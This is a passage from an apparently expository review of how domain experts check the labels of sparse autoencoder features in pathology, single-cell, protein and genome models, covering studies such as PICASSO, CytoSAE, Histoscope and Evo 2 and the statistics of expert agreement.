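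Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues write that the pathologists confirmed that the features were recognisable and clinically meaningful. They report no features that the two pathologists failed to name, no labels that the pathologists rejected, and no disagreements between them.

### Hobnail cells and EGFR mutations

One of PICASSO's labels led to a claim about cancer itself. Some lung tumours have a mutation in the gene EGFR, and patients with these tumours may benefit from a particular class of drugs. Pathologists can't readily see the mutation on an ordinary stained slide, but models can predict it from one. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained a classifier to do this and ranked the SAE's features by how much each contributed to the prediction. The strongest examples of each of the top two features showed "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the hollow centre of a gland.

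Across 530 patients, the two features' activity correlated with the mutation at 0.189 and 0.330. Both correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Squaring them gives the share of variation in mutation status that each feature accounts for, about 4% and 11%. Some association was almost guaranteed, since the team had picked the features because the classifier relied on them, and the patients came from the collection used to train the classifier.

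The generated images then showed a difference between two features that had looked alike. Turning up the first produced more hobnail glands along with the tissue around them. Turning up the second mostly changed the lining of the glands, making its cells longer, darker and more abnormal. In its figure, the team labels the first feature "Hobnailing" and the second "Tumor with elongated nuclei", which is the closest the study comes to correcting a label.

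The label of the first feature may need correcting too. The team compared both features with gene activity measured at 7,505 points on tissue from two patients. The first feature was associated with immune genes and pathways that activate T cells, a type of white blood cell. These results fit a mixture of tumour and surrounding tissue better than "hobnailing", which describes only the shape of the tumour cells.

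Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues present hobnailing as a previously unrecognised marker of EGFR mutations. But Ninomiya and colleagues had already reported a correlation between hobnail cells and EGFR mutations in the journal *Lung Cancer* in 2009. The earlier report makes the link more believable, although Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues say the marker needs validation in independent groups of patients.

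The evidence is stronger for the label "tissue folding", a fault in slide preparation. The team sorted 2,000 patches by hand into folded and clean, trained a simple classifier to distinguish them using the SAE features, and used Emb2Img to check the features it relied on. They kept five features and don't say how many they discarded. They then trained a tumour detector on data in which folds occurred mainly in normal tissue, so it learned to treat folds as a sign of normal tissue. When they tested it on data with the opposite pattern, the share of tumours it detected fell from 99% to 61%. Switching off the fold features brought the share back to 95%, which probably wouldn't have happened if the label had been badly wrong.

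### A random sample of blood-cell features

Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *CytoSAE*, came closer to a review with countable results. They trained an SAE on DinoBloom-B, a model for images of blood cells, using 41,906 single-cell images. About 2,900 of its 49,152 features had a high average activation. The team sorted these into ten clusters and drew five features at random from each. A cytomorphologist (a specialist who diagnoses blood diseases from how cells look) with about 15 years of experience then judged whether each of the 50 represented a meaningful concept.

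This is a proper sample, so the team could have reported a rate, though only for one expert and for strongly active features. But they published no tally, writing only that the expert's labels confirmed that the SAE had captured "various morphologically relevant features".

The researchers do give counts for a second review, which compared two subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia, each named after a fusion of two genes. For each subtype, they picked the 50 features most characteristic of it relative to the other. Experts then judged whether each feature showed a sign of the disease that a cytomorphologist would recognise. They accepted 32 of 50 for CBFB::MYH11 and 10 of 50 for PML::RARA. A larger statistical difference between the subtypes didn't always make a feature easier to recognise. For CBFB::MYH11, the experts accepted five of the ten features with the largest difference and 27 of the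 other 40.

The remaining 58 features had no earlier labels for the experts to overturn. An expert could recognise a feature as an ordinary lymphocyte and still answer no, since the question was about the disease. Some of the 58 might reflect signs that haematologists haven't noticed yet, and others might reflect differences in how laboratories prepared the blood samples. It is also unclear how strict the experts were. The signs they accepted for PML::RARA include some that suggest anaemia, which is common in many leukaemias. The team doesn't describe mixing in features from the other subtype or features chosen at random, so it is unknown how often the experts would have accepted those.

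CytoSAE helps the expert choose exact labels by marking the part of the cell to which a feature responds. The team could do this because DinoBloom-B divides each picture into small squares and the SAE gives a separate activation for each square. In one example, two features were active on the granules inside eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Without the marking, an expert might reasonably have labeled the features as representing the whole cell.

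In a 2024 study, Le and colleagues at PathAI, a company that makes pathology software, compared features with cell counts. The 2025 version, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, reports that individual features correlate strongly with the number of plasma cells, lymphocytes or other cell types in an image. These counts support the features' names, so the names depend less on a pathologist's impression. The researchers found no such features in a model trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that the pathology model learned them from tissue. They call the features monosemantic but add that "complete monosemanticity" needs more work. A correlation with lymphocyte counts can't show that a feature is completely monosemantic, because the feature may also respond to something else.

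Zhao, Maliga and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional and interpretable representation of histology using AI foundation models*, trained an SAE on a third pathology model, UNI. They released it with code that pathologists elsewhere can use to map where each feature is active on their own slides. The instructions explain how to compute the maps, but not who named the features, how that person chose them or whether anyone rejected a label. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues plan to release PICASSO's code once a journal has published their article.

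### Naming the concept first in Evo 2

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. A biologist can't name its features the way a pathologist names a tissue feature. In *contrastive feature search*, a blog post explaining the method used to search for Evo 2's features, Mukherjee points out that even very experienced biologists can't tell what a stretch of DNA letters means without annotations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, and scientists at the Arc Institute, the nonprofit that developed Evo 2, therefore worked in the reverse order, starting from a concept that biologists had already marked in genomes and searching for the feature that fits it.

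Suppose the concept is "coding region", a stretch of DNA that contains the instructions for a protein. For each of the SAE's 32,768 features, the team computes

$$d_j = \text{mean activation of feature } j \text{ inside coding regions} - \text{mean activation outside them}$$

and looks at the features with the largest $d_j$. The subtraction removes features that are active everywhere. A feature for bacterial DNA in general would have a high average inside coding regions, but also outside them, so its $d_j$ would be close to zero. The team found features in this way for coding regions, for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of human genes, and for helices in the proteins that the DNA encodes.

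With this method, domain experts contribute mainly by choosing the concept and providing the annotations, before anyone has looked at a feature. One feature always has the largest $d_j$, even if the model never learned the concept, so the search needs a second check. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes one, the domain-adjusted F1 score that Simon and Zou introduced for proteins, and reports that it confirmed the relevance of "many" features. It doesn't report how many concepts the team tried without success. The team also chose which layer of Evo 2 to study because it had the "most interesting biologically-relevant features on an initial inspection", so the examples may not be representative of other layers.

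The best-known example is a feature for prophages, viral genomes that have become part of a bacterium's DNA. The team found it by comparing prophages with the surrounding DNA in 100 bacterial genomes. In *E. coli*, it is active on annotated prophages and on spacers, short fragments of viral DNA that bacteria store in CRISPR arrays as a defence against infection. The feature remained active when the team scrambled the spacers, so they concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not just memorised viral sequences. A microbiologist outside the team might object that a scrambled spacer is no longer viral DNA, so the feature may partly respond to the layout of the array.

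An outside group (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026, in *LAMBDA*) has since tested the feature on a much larger set of 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active almost only on the prophages, but in others it was weakly active throughout or active mostly outside the prophages. After the group cleaned up the signal, the feature's average score was 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's internal activity scored 0.680, and geNomad, a conventional tool for finding viral DNA, scored about 0.79.

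"Prophage" is therefore a fair label for the feature in some species and a poor one in others, which the *E. coli* example could not have shown. This may be partly because bacteria carry other mobile DNA that resembles prophages. Lindsey and colleagues manually reviewed 305 regions that at least two DNA models had marked as viral but that had no prophage annotation. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 possible ones. The other 191 showed only weak signs of a virus, looked like other mobile DNA or were unlikely to be viral. The review covered the models' predictions, not the feature, but a prophage feature could easily activate on DNA that isn't from a prophage too.

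Chemists and materials scientists could name features in models of molecules and crystals, as pathologists did for Virchow2. Goodfire announced a partnership with Radical AI in July 2025 to apply interpretability to materials science, but the announcement is not evidence that any feature label is correct. A chemist's review, like a pathologist's, would have to report which features the reviewer saw and how many of them made no sense to the reviewer.

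### Why these collaborations don't yield a rate

A confirmation rate is the number of labels that experts accept divided by the number they review. The collaborations seldom report both.

| Review | Who supplied the names or judgements | How the team chose the features | Reviewed | Accepted or named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICASSO | Two pathologists, both co-authors | Often the most active or most influential | Not reported | About 40 at most in the main text |
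| CytoSAE, general sample | One cytomorphologist | At random, among strongly active features | 50 | Not reported |
| CytoSAE, leukaemia lists | Experts, number not given | Largest difference between two subtypes | 100 | 42 |
| Evo 2 | Goodfire and Arc scientists, using existing annotations | Best fit to a chosen concept | Not reported | About a dozen concepts |

For PICASSO, the number of features the pathologists looked at is missing, so the same published paper could reflect very different success rates. The rate would be 100% if they looked at 40 features and named them all, but 10% if they looked at 400 and the team published the 40 clearest.

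Even a full count would not apply to features the team never showed to anyone, because features that are very active or that strongly influence a classifier may be easier to name than the rest. CytoSAE's sample of 50 avoids this problem within its group of strongly active features, but most of the SAE's features fall outside that group.

PICASSO's pathologists were also asked to find a common pattern in each set of patches, and the methods don't mention an option to answer that there was none. People readily find resemblances when told to look for them. Mixing in sets of randomly chosen patches would have shown how often the two pathologists named a pattern that wasn't there. The labels may still be right, and a pathologist is unlikely to mistake a sheet of lymphocytes for anything else. The risk of error is greater for subtle labels, which are also the most likely to tell pathologists something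 new.

An advantage of open collaboration over a stricter test is that experts can say what they need to see. Pathologists needed to compare examples with more and less of a feature. Blood specialists could be more exact when they saw where in the cell a feature was active, and genome scientists needed annotations before they could start. A team that had only sent out the strongest examples with a questionnaire might have recorded many features as unnamed when experts could have named them with a better display.

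The collaborations are also good evidence that specialist models contain features that experts can name. A few convincing examples are enough to show this, and the lymphocyte and tissue-fold features qualify. Researchers would need to measure proportions to show that most features have a meaning or that most labels are right.

### Naming as a stage of discovery

Researchers who work this way mostly describe naming features as a step towards a discovery, with testing to follow. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues present PICASSO as a source of hypotheses. Lazard and colleagues call manual image interpretation the bottleneck between a slide and a hypothesis. When Goodfire announced a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic on genome models, it described the goal as finding out what the models have learned, possibly including disease markers that nobody knows yet. The Mayo Clinic has a financial interest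 in the technology. On this view, it is too early to ask what share of labels are confirmed, because even if nine in ten were wrong, the work would be worthwhile if the tenth led to a new marker.

This is a reasonable defence of the hobnail label, because anyone with slides and mutation tests from new patients can check it, but it is weaker when researchers treat the names as settled facts. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also recommend PICASSO to regulators for auditing models, and they audited a detector of breast cancer in lymph nodes themselves. Switching off the five most influential features changed the detector's output from tumour to normal in over 80% of the images. They concluded that the detector relies on accepted signs of cancer. But when they turned up the second most influential feature, both tumour cells and lymphocytes increased. Healthy lymph nodes are full of lymphocytes,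 so it matters whether this feature represents a real pattern of tumour spread or two separate things. A wrong label wastes some laboratory time in a search for hypotheses, but in an audit it could lead a regulator to trust the detector for the wrong reason.

The defence also depends on someone doing the later tests. Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* describes a case in which the same group did them. Lindsey and colleagues at Goodfire and Tufts University examined how the protein model ESM-2 represents about 600 proteins of unknown function from viruses that infect bacteria. About 90 lay far from every protein with a known function and formed 31 clusters, much as undiscovered protein families would.

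The group then searched the protein databases for similar sequences. They found a near-identical match for 94% of the 600 proteins, usually one that was also listed as "uncharacterized". Only 32 had no relative, and seven of those were among the 90 that had looked new in the model's output. The group then predicted the three-dimensional structures of the 32 and found no new fold. If they had stopped after the first step, they could have announced 31 new protein families. They worked with the model's full lists of numbers, not SAE features, but researchers may be tempted to claim a discovery in the same way when no expert can name a feature.

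## Blinded studies in which domain experts rate features

To measure how often experts accept a model's features, researchers have to choose the features in advance, ask the same question about each one, and keep the raters from knowing which answer the team hopes for. Few studies of specialist models do all of this. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) makes this criticism of research on genome models. Its team used a language model to record, from published papers, how researchers validated their explanations and how many separate cases they showed. The team did not count a model's good predictions as validation.

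Three studies of SAE features, one each on tissue, single cells and proteins, come closest to giving a rate. They mainly test whether a feature is coherent, meaning that an expert can see one pattern in its examples, and not whether a label describes that pattern correctly.

### Two pathologists and the features of UNI

*Histoscope* (Hossain, Bell and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for inspecting SAE features in pathology models and reports a test of it with two blinded pathologists. The model was UNI, which turns each tissue patch into 1,024 numbers, and the patches came from SPIDER-colorectal, a collection of bowel tissue images sorted by diagnostic class. The SAE has 49,152 features, of which the 250 strongest stay active on each patch, according to its download page (mnhcorp, *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*).

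Histoscope ranks features by how selective they are for a diagnostic class, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

1. Rank all patches by how strongly they activate the feature.
2. Go down the list. At every patch that belongs to the class in question, note what share of the patches so far belong to that class.
3. Average these shares. The result is 1 if every patch of the class ranks above all the others.

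The tool also classifies features as monosemantic or polysemantic. The pathologists judged the same features from panels of images, and their verdicts compare with the tool's classifications as follows.

| Tool's verdict | Pathologists: monosemantic | Pathologists: not monosemantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Polysemantic | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| Both groups | 82 | 6 | 88 |

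The pathologists agreed with the tool on every feature it classified as monosemantic, but disagreed on 84% of those it classified as polysemantic. The tool's classifications still carry some information, because all six features that the pathologists rejected were in its polysemantic group, which would happen by chance only about once in 200 times. But its classifications matched the pathologists' on just 56 of the 88 features, a kappa of about 0.18.

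Hossain and colleagues attribute most of the 32 disagreements to tissue patterns that occur in several diagnostic classes. If a feature perfectly detects a pattern that is equally common in two classes, about half of its top patches come from each class, so its AUPRC can't rise much above 0.5 for either. The feature then looks like a mixture when judged by class, even though a pathologist sees the same pattern in all the top patches.

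Matching against Swiss-Prot has the same weakness, but here the pathologists' ratings make it possible to measure. Filtering by the tool's output would have discarded 32 of the 82 features (39%) that pathologists found coherent.

The abstract also reports that the pathologists judged 82% of panels monosemantic overall. This doesn't match the table, which gives 82 of 88, or 93%. If the 82% counts each feature once, there must have been at least 100 panels. With exactly 100, the pathologists would have rejected all 12 that aren't in the table. The abstract doesn't describe these 12, so they might have been control panels of unrelated patches. In that case the rejections would be reassuring, because they would show that the pathologists didn't just approve every panel. They might also have been ordinary features that the tool couldn't classify, and then 82% would be the fairer summary.

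It also doesn't report how often the two pathologists agreed, or how the team combined their answers when they disagreed. The downloadable files don't include the pathologists' responses, so outsiders can't use the files to calculate the agreement.

### What 50 out of 50 can show

A perfect score on 50 features doesn't mean that the tool never makes a mistake. Let $p$ be the true error rate, meaning the share of features classified as monosemantic that the pathologists would reject if they saw all of them. If the 50 features are a random draw, the chance of seeing no errors is

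$$(1-p)^{50}$$

With a true error rate of 2%, this is 0.36, so a perfect score would be quite unsurprising. With a rate of 10%, it is about 0.005. The usual convention is to find the rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

The result is therefore compatible with any true error rate up to about 6%. For a sample of $n$ items without errors, this upper bound is approximately $3/n$, which also gives 6% here. To get the bound below 1%, the pathologists would have had to review 299 features without rejecting one.

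Some researchers use a stricter convention. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a system that collects facts about plants and animals from texts. One person checked the biology in 50 of its records and found all 50 correct. The team reports a lower bound of 92.86% on accuracy, which allows an error rate of up to 7.1%. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the equation above gives the same 7.1%, so the two bounds differ only in confidence level. The team adds that such a check doesn't establish that any individual record is correct, and the same limit applies to individual features.

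The bound covers only features chosen in the same way as the 50. Histoscope ranks features by their selectivity for a diagnostic class, and very selective features are probably among the easiest to recognise. The 50 are about 0.1% of the SAE's 49,152 features, and a random draw from the full set could have a much higher share of incoherent ones, which the calculation would not detect. The calculation also counts an error only when the pathologists reject a panel. If they tend to see patterns where there are none, the true error rate could be above 6%.

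The figure for the polysemantic group is also uncertain. With 32 of 38 features judged coherent, the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 93%. Even at the low end, the tool was wrong about most of the group.

### An immunologist and two single-cell models

Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-Seq Foundation Models*, chose their features at random, so their result applies to a much wider range of features. They studied two models that learn from single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is in an individual cell. scGPT represents each cell with 512 numbers, and scVI uses 50. They trained SAEs with 5,000 features for scGPT and 500 for scVI on about 592,000 immune cells.

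A pathologist can look at a tissue patch, but a cell in these data is just a list of gene activities, so the team first had to find out which genes a feature responds to. They took a cell $x$ that activates the feature strongly and the most similar cell $c$ that doesn't activate it at all. They then replaced the activity of one gene at a time in $x$ with its value in $c$:

$$a_\ell = h(x) - h(x_{\ell \leftarrow c})$$

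Here $h(x)$ is the feature's activation on the cell, and $x_{\ell \leftarrow c}$ is the same cell with gene $\ell$ replaced. A gene has a high score if replacing it makes the activation fall a lot. The team averaged the scores over the ten cells that activate the feature most, using three comparison cells for each.

An older method lists the genes that are more active in cells with the feature than in cells without it. Many of these genes may just accompany the pattern the feature detects. Claye and colleagues replaced the top genes from each list step by step and found that replacing the genes from their own list reduced the feature's activation more. Their method could still miss some genes, since replacing one gene may do little if a feature responds equally well to several related ones.

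For the blinded study, the team randomly chose 20 features and 20 neurons from each model, 80 items in all. A neuron is one position in the model's own list of numbers. An unnamed immunologist saw the top genes for each item in an interactive display and could hover over a gene to read a short description. The possible verdicts included a cell type, a biological process, a signal that was present but unclear, and no interpretation.

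The immunologist could interpret more features than neurons in both models, but nearly half of the features remained uninterpreted. Claye and colleagues write that these "could not be interpreted by either the expert or the pathway enrichment method", an automatic method run in parallel. This may mean that the immunologist and the enrichment method failed on the same features, or that each failed on nearly half. In the first case, the immunologist alone may have failed to interpret more than half.

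The sample is also small. If 20 of the 40 features had no name, the 95% interval would run from 35% to 65%, and it would be wider for either model alone. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a larger study without experts, gives a similar figure. In its atlas of features from scGPT and another single-cell model, Geneformer, 41 to 55% of features matched no term in the databases it used.

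The atlas team asked whether these unmatched features are noise. At least 95% of them tend to be active together with features that do have a match, but this is weak evidence that they mean something. As the team points out, nearly all the features fall into just 6 to 12 large groups, so almost any feature would share a group with a matched one.

Claye and colleagues suggest that some of their unnamed features reflect biology that nobody knows yet. Another reason they give is that the immunologist relied on the Protein Atlas and PubMed articles, neither of which was part of the display. An immunologist with more time or better tools might be able to name some of these features. Because there was only one rater, the study cannot show whether a feature lacks a clear meaning or this immunologist did not recognise it.

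### Pathway terms next to the immunologist's labels

The automatic method, gene set enrichment analysis, starts from the same ranked list of genes. It takes known biological processes from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do, and checks whether the genes in each process cluster near the top of the list. The process with the highest score becomes the label. Claye and colleagues show four features with both labels.

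| Feature | Label from the Gene Ontology | Immunologist's label |
|---|---|---|
| scGPT, 28 | Skin development; elsewhere keratinocyte differentiation | Terminal differentiation of keratinized squamous epithelia |
| scGPT, 31 | Antigen processing and presentation of exogenous peptide antigen | Presentation of exogenous peptides by myeloid antigen-presenting cells |
| scVI, 9 | Positive regulation of canonical NF-kappaB signal transduction | Activated antigen-presenting cells |
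| scVI, 13 | Positive regulation of immune response | Plasmacytoid dendritic cells |

The immunologist wrote these labels from the gene lists without editing the automatic ones, but comparing the two sets shows how an expert would correct an automatic label. For feature 28, the automatic label is skin development, and the immunologist's is more specific: the last stage in the formation of the skin's outer layers. For feature 31, both labels describe how a cell displays fragments of foreign proteins to the immune system, and the immunologist's also specifies which cells do it.

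The change for feature 9 is larger. NF-kappaB is a signalling pathway that many kinds of cell use, for example during inflammation. The automatic label has some basis, because the feature's top genes include TNF and BIRC3, which belong to that pathway. But they also include CD86 and HLA-DPB1, which antigen-presenting cells use when they activate T cells. The immunologist took these genes together as signs of a cell type in a particular state. Whether this counts as correcting the label or overturning it depends on how much of the original has to remain. Neither label explains why the top ten also includes genes for haemoglobin and albumin, the main protein in blood plasma.

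The automatic label for feature 13, "positive regulation of immune response", applies to so many immune cells that it hardly identifies anything. The catalogue the team used lists processes, not cell types, so the automatic method could not have produced the label "plasmacytoid dendritic cells" (a rare type of immune cell), however good the gene list was. The immunologist was less sure of this label and noted that some of the genes don't fit.

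Claye and colleagues list other weaknesses of the automatic method. The catalogue has no process for 5,113 of the 8,000 genes that scVI reads, or for 270 of the 1,200 that scGPT reads. Biologists have also studied some areas in far more detail than others, which biases labels towards well-known processes. The paper gives two different automatic labels for feature 28, one in a figure and one in a table.

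The team selected all four features as examples because they had good interpretations, so they don't show how often an expert would correct a pathway term. The immunologist's label and the automatic one also depend on the same ranked genes, so if the ranking is wrong, both labels will be wrong.

The team checked one more label by training a simple classifier to tell from the features which phase of the cell cycle a cell is in. As expected, a feature labelled "active mitotic program" counted in favour of the phase around cell division and against the earlier phase in which the cell copies its DNA. Two other influential features were labelled "mixed replication/mitosis signature", which implies that they aren't specific to one phase. This is modest support, because the classifier was right only 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and the team had assigned the phases from known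 marker genes.

### Protein features compared with ESM-2's neurons

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained SAEs on the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. They built a viewer called InterProt, which lines up the proteins that activate a feature most and colours their 3D structures by activation strength. The February 2025 preprint contains no rating study. Adams and Bai interpreted the features themselves, with help from several named people on Twitter/X.

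The version for a machine learning conference in July 2025 reportedly adds a blinded comparison in which human experts rated SAE features and ESM-2's neurons. They judged about 80% of the features interpretable, but very few neurons. Neither the preprint nor the published abstract identifies the raters, so it is unclear whether any were authors.

That matters more than usual in this design. An SAE feature is inactive on most of a protein, while a neuron usually has some activity almost everywhere, so someone who has spent months looking at both could probably tell them apart even with the names hidden. A biologist who had never seen either would find this harder. The same problem could affect the immunologist's comparison of features with neurons, although they are harder to tell apart from a list of genes than from a coloured protein.

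The gap between features and neurons is so large that slight accidental unblinding is unlikely to explain all of it. The 80% figure is less robust, since it depends on how strict the raters were and what they counted as interpretable. It also can't be compared directly with the result for single cells, because an immunologist who has to name a cell type from ten genes faces a harder task than a rater who decides whether coloured regions on a set of proteins look alike.

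### Coherent features with the wrong label

A rater could correctly call a feature interpretable and still misname it. For example, Adams and colleagues describe a feature that activates strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that make bacteria resistant to some antibiotics, but barely activates on similar helices in other proteins. A rater who looked only at the coloured region would see a helix every time and might well label the feature "alpha helix", which would be far too broad.

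Naming a feature after what it helps predict can also produce a wrong label. In an early layer of ESM-2, the feature that a simple classifier used most to recognise helices detects proline, an amino acid that often sits at the ends of helices. The feature it used most for disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, responds to the beginning of the protein chain, where such regions are common. Automatic labelling based on these tasks would have wrongly named the features "helix" and "disorder". Adams and colleagues identified what the features detect by looking at where they were active.

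A count of accepted labels doesn't distinguish incoherent features from badly described ones, a problem that Paulo and Belrose raise about automatic scores. A study can tell them apart by having raters first look at the examples without a label and decide whether they have something in common. The raters then see the label and judge whether it fits, ideally with some labels from other features mixed in.

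*Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) is a partial example. Its features are short pieces of code that compute something from a DNA sequence, not directions inside a model, and each has a written rationale. A biologist who specialises in gene regulation scored 20 of them from 1 to 5 on two scales. The average score was 4.89 for how accurately the rationale describes the code and its relevance to the task, and 4.58 for whether the proposed mechanism is a single, coherent and plausible phenomenon.

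The lower second score suggests that a description can be accurate even when the feature it describes is less clear-cut biologically. But the difference is small, both scores are close to the maximum, and the 20 features were the top ones for their task. The scales also mix several questions, so a feature would lose points on the second scale for being either implausible or a mixture. Rating features inside a model would be harder, because there is no code a biologist could read to find out what a feature computes.

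By this distinction, the pathologists in Histoscope tested only coherence. The tool's "label" meant only that a feature was monosemantic, so the 50 confirmations don't show that anyone could correctly name what those features detect. The InterProt raters also judged interpretability in general. The immunologist's study required names, but no second expert checked them, and the pathway terms are a poor standard for checking them. None of the three studies measured how often experts confirm existing labels, which users of MAIRA-2's or ESMC's published labels would need to know.

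### Radiologists have yet to do this

There seems to be no comparable study in which radiologists rate SAE features. In *MedSAE* and the work by Wesp and colleagues, MedGemma named the features. Wesp and colleagues tested it only on the 100 features per model that scored highest on an automatic measure of monosemanticity, and it probably did better on those than it would on a random sample.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), an AI agent audited candidate features from a classifier for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), a job that would suit a radiologist. In the training data, every patient with the condition also had a chest drain. For each feature, the agent received the five X-rays that activated it most, with the active areas highlighted. The instructions told the agent about the drains in advance, which is reasonable if the aim is to find and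 remove drain features quickly. But it means the audit wasn't blinded, and the same would be true if a physician had known what the team suspected.

Radiologists have checked the labels of whole images in a very similar way. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two board-certified radiologists each reviewed 120 images from each of two large public collections, 20 for each of six labels. They marked whether they agreed with each label and proposed a replacement if they didn't. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in both collections. When they rejected a "lung cancer" label, they proposed "no finding" in 18 cases and an infection or effusion in 13.

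Those labels came from software that reads radiology reports, and MAIRA-2's feature labels also came from report text. The two kinds of label may be wrong at different rates, because a feature's label has to fit many images at once. But radiologists could check feature labels in almost the same way, looking at a page of X-rays instead of a single one, and count how many labels they confirmed, corrected and overturned.

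## How far domain experts agree with one another

Hossain and colleagues don't report how often Histoscope's two pathologists agreed, and the immunologist who named single-cell features worked alone. Experts can agree on a label and still be wrong, but how often they agree limits how much one expert's judgment can establish.

### Four pathologists and images generated from UNI

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, measured agreement among four pathologists on images generated from UNI, the model that Histoscope also examined. The images represented whole classes or regions of UNI's internal space, and the study didn't use an SAE. The task was still much like reviewing features, because the pathologists had to look at something derived from a model and say what it stands for.

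The team added a simple classifier to UNI and trained it on nine kinds of bowel tissue and, separately, on sets of up to 11 cancers. They then generated two kinds of image. A class visualisation starts as random noise, and a program changes it in 8,192 small steps to raise the classifier's score for one class as far as possible:

$$\text{image}^* = \underset{\text{image}}{\arg\max}\; s_c(\text{image})$$

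Here $s_c$ is the score for class $c$, such as smooth muscle. The model itself stays fixed throughout.

An activation atlas covers many classes at once, and the team built it in four steps.

1. They recorded UNI's internal activity for every training patch at the 14th of its 24 layers.
2. They placed the patches on a flat map, with similar patches close together.
3. They laid a grid over the map and averaged the activity of the patches in each square.
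4. For each square, they generated an image that produces this average activity in UNI.

Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, labelled real patches and both kinds of generated image in random order. They assigned each image one class or marked it as uncertain, without seeing the correct answers. The paper credits five co-authors with interpreting the visualisations, so the four pathologists were probably members of the team.

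The preprint *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) reports the exact agreement figures as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Images | Choices | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Real patches, bowel tissue | 9 tissue types | 0.75 |
| Class visualisations, bowel tissue | 9 tissue types | 0.31 |
| Atlas, bowel tissue | 9 tissue types | 0.58 |
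| Atlas, smallest cancer set | 4 broad groups | 0.82 |
| Atlas, smallest cancer set | 5 subclasses | 0.59 |
| Atlas, middle cancer set | 4 broad groups | 0.30 |
| Atlas, largest cancer set | 7 broad groups | 0.37 |
| Atlas, largest cancer set | 11 subclasses | 0.11 |

Broad cancer categories help pathologists agree only if the categories also look distinct. The preprint's abstract reports a kappa of 0.82 for "coarse cancer groupings", but that result holds only for the smallest set, in which pathologists had to distinguish lymphoma, melanoma, sarcoma and adenocarcinoma (cancer that forms glands), which look very different. The middle set also had four groups, but two were kidney cancers and a third was a lung cancer, and kappa was only 0.30.

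Finer categories lowered agreement in both sets where the table allows a comparison. In the smallest set, the only change was to split adenocarcinoma into colon and rectal adenocarcinoma, which look much alike under a microscope, and kappa fell from 0.82 to 0.59.

The 0.11 is less certain than the other figures. According to the published version, one of the subclass kappas covers fewer than half of the atlas images, because the calculation left out any image that a pathologist marked as uncertain. That kappa is probably the 0.11, since a related measure that can handle missing answers gives 0.24 for the same set.

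### Real images as a baseline

Experts may disagree about a generated image because the image is poor or because they can't reliably draw the distinction on any image. Gustav and colleagues could separate these explanations because the same pathologists had also labelled real patches. For bowel tissue, kappa was 0.75 on real patches, which shows that the pathologists can distinguish the nine types. Most of the fall to 0.31 on generated images must therefore come from the class visualisations or from what the classifier had learned.

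The colours in a class visualisation don't match those of a stained slide, so the pathologists had to rely on texture, cell density and arrangement. They could still recognise fat, lymphocytes, normal bowel lining and tumour, but they often confused smooth muscle with the connective tissue around a tumour, probably in part because both contain long, thin cells and stain pink.

With the 11 cancers, the pathologists agreed less even on real patches, so a low kappa on the visualisations is weaker evidence that the visualisations were poor. But the visualisations still contributed to the low agreement. Real patches scored better than class visualisations in all 42 comparisons, which used several measures of accuracy and agreement.

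The baseline is harder to apply to the atlases, because a square can average patches from several classes and so may have no single right answer. The preprint concluded that overlap between cancers in the atlas reflected "intrinsic pathological complexity rather than visualization artifacts". The published version says only that the overlap and the experts' disagreement tend to occur together, which is all the evidence shows. It also warns against reading distances on the flat map as measurements.

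A study of SAE features could include the same control with little extra work. Before asking pathologists whether a feature represents hobnail cells, a team could have them sort ordinary patches with and without hobnail cells. If the pathologists disagreed on those patches, their judgment of the feature would be weak evidence of what it represents.

### Three readers for every prostate sample

*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline of this kind for prostate cancer. Pathologists grade the disease by Gleason pattern, from 3 (the tumour still forms recognisable glands) to 5 (it hardly forms any). The team divided the three patterns into nine "explanations", such as poorly formed glands, and divided these again into sub-explanations. Panels of three pathologists then outlined what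 they saw on 1,015 cores (small round samples of tissue). The team used the annotations to train a model called GleasonXAI.

| Level of detail | Kappa, lowest to highest panel | Tissue with a majority label | Tissue where all three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleason pattern | 0.23 to 1.00 | 98% | 61% |
| Explanation | −0.05 to 0.86 | 86% | 45% |
| Sub-explanation | −0.22 to 0.85 | 68% | 30% |

A negative kappa means the readers agreed less often than they would by chance. Agreement in the top row is probably overstated, because the pathologists saw the Gleason pattern that earlier graders had assigned to each area before they explained it. They were free to disagree, but many will have followed the suggestion. This influence can't explain the further drop from explanations to sub-explanations.

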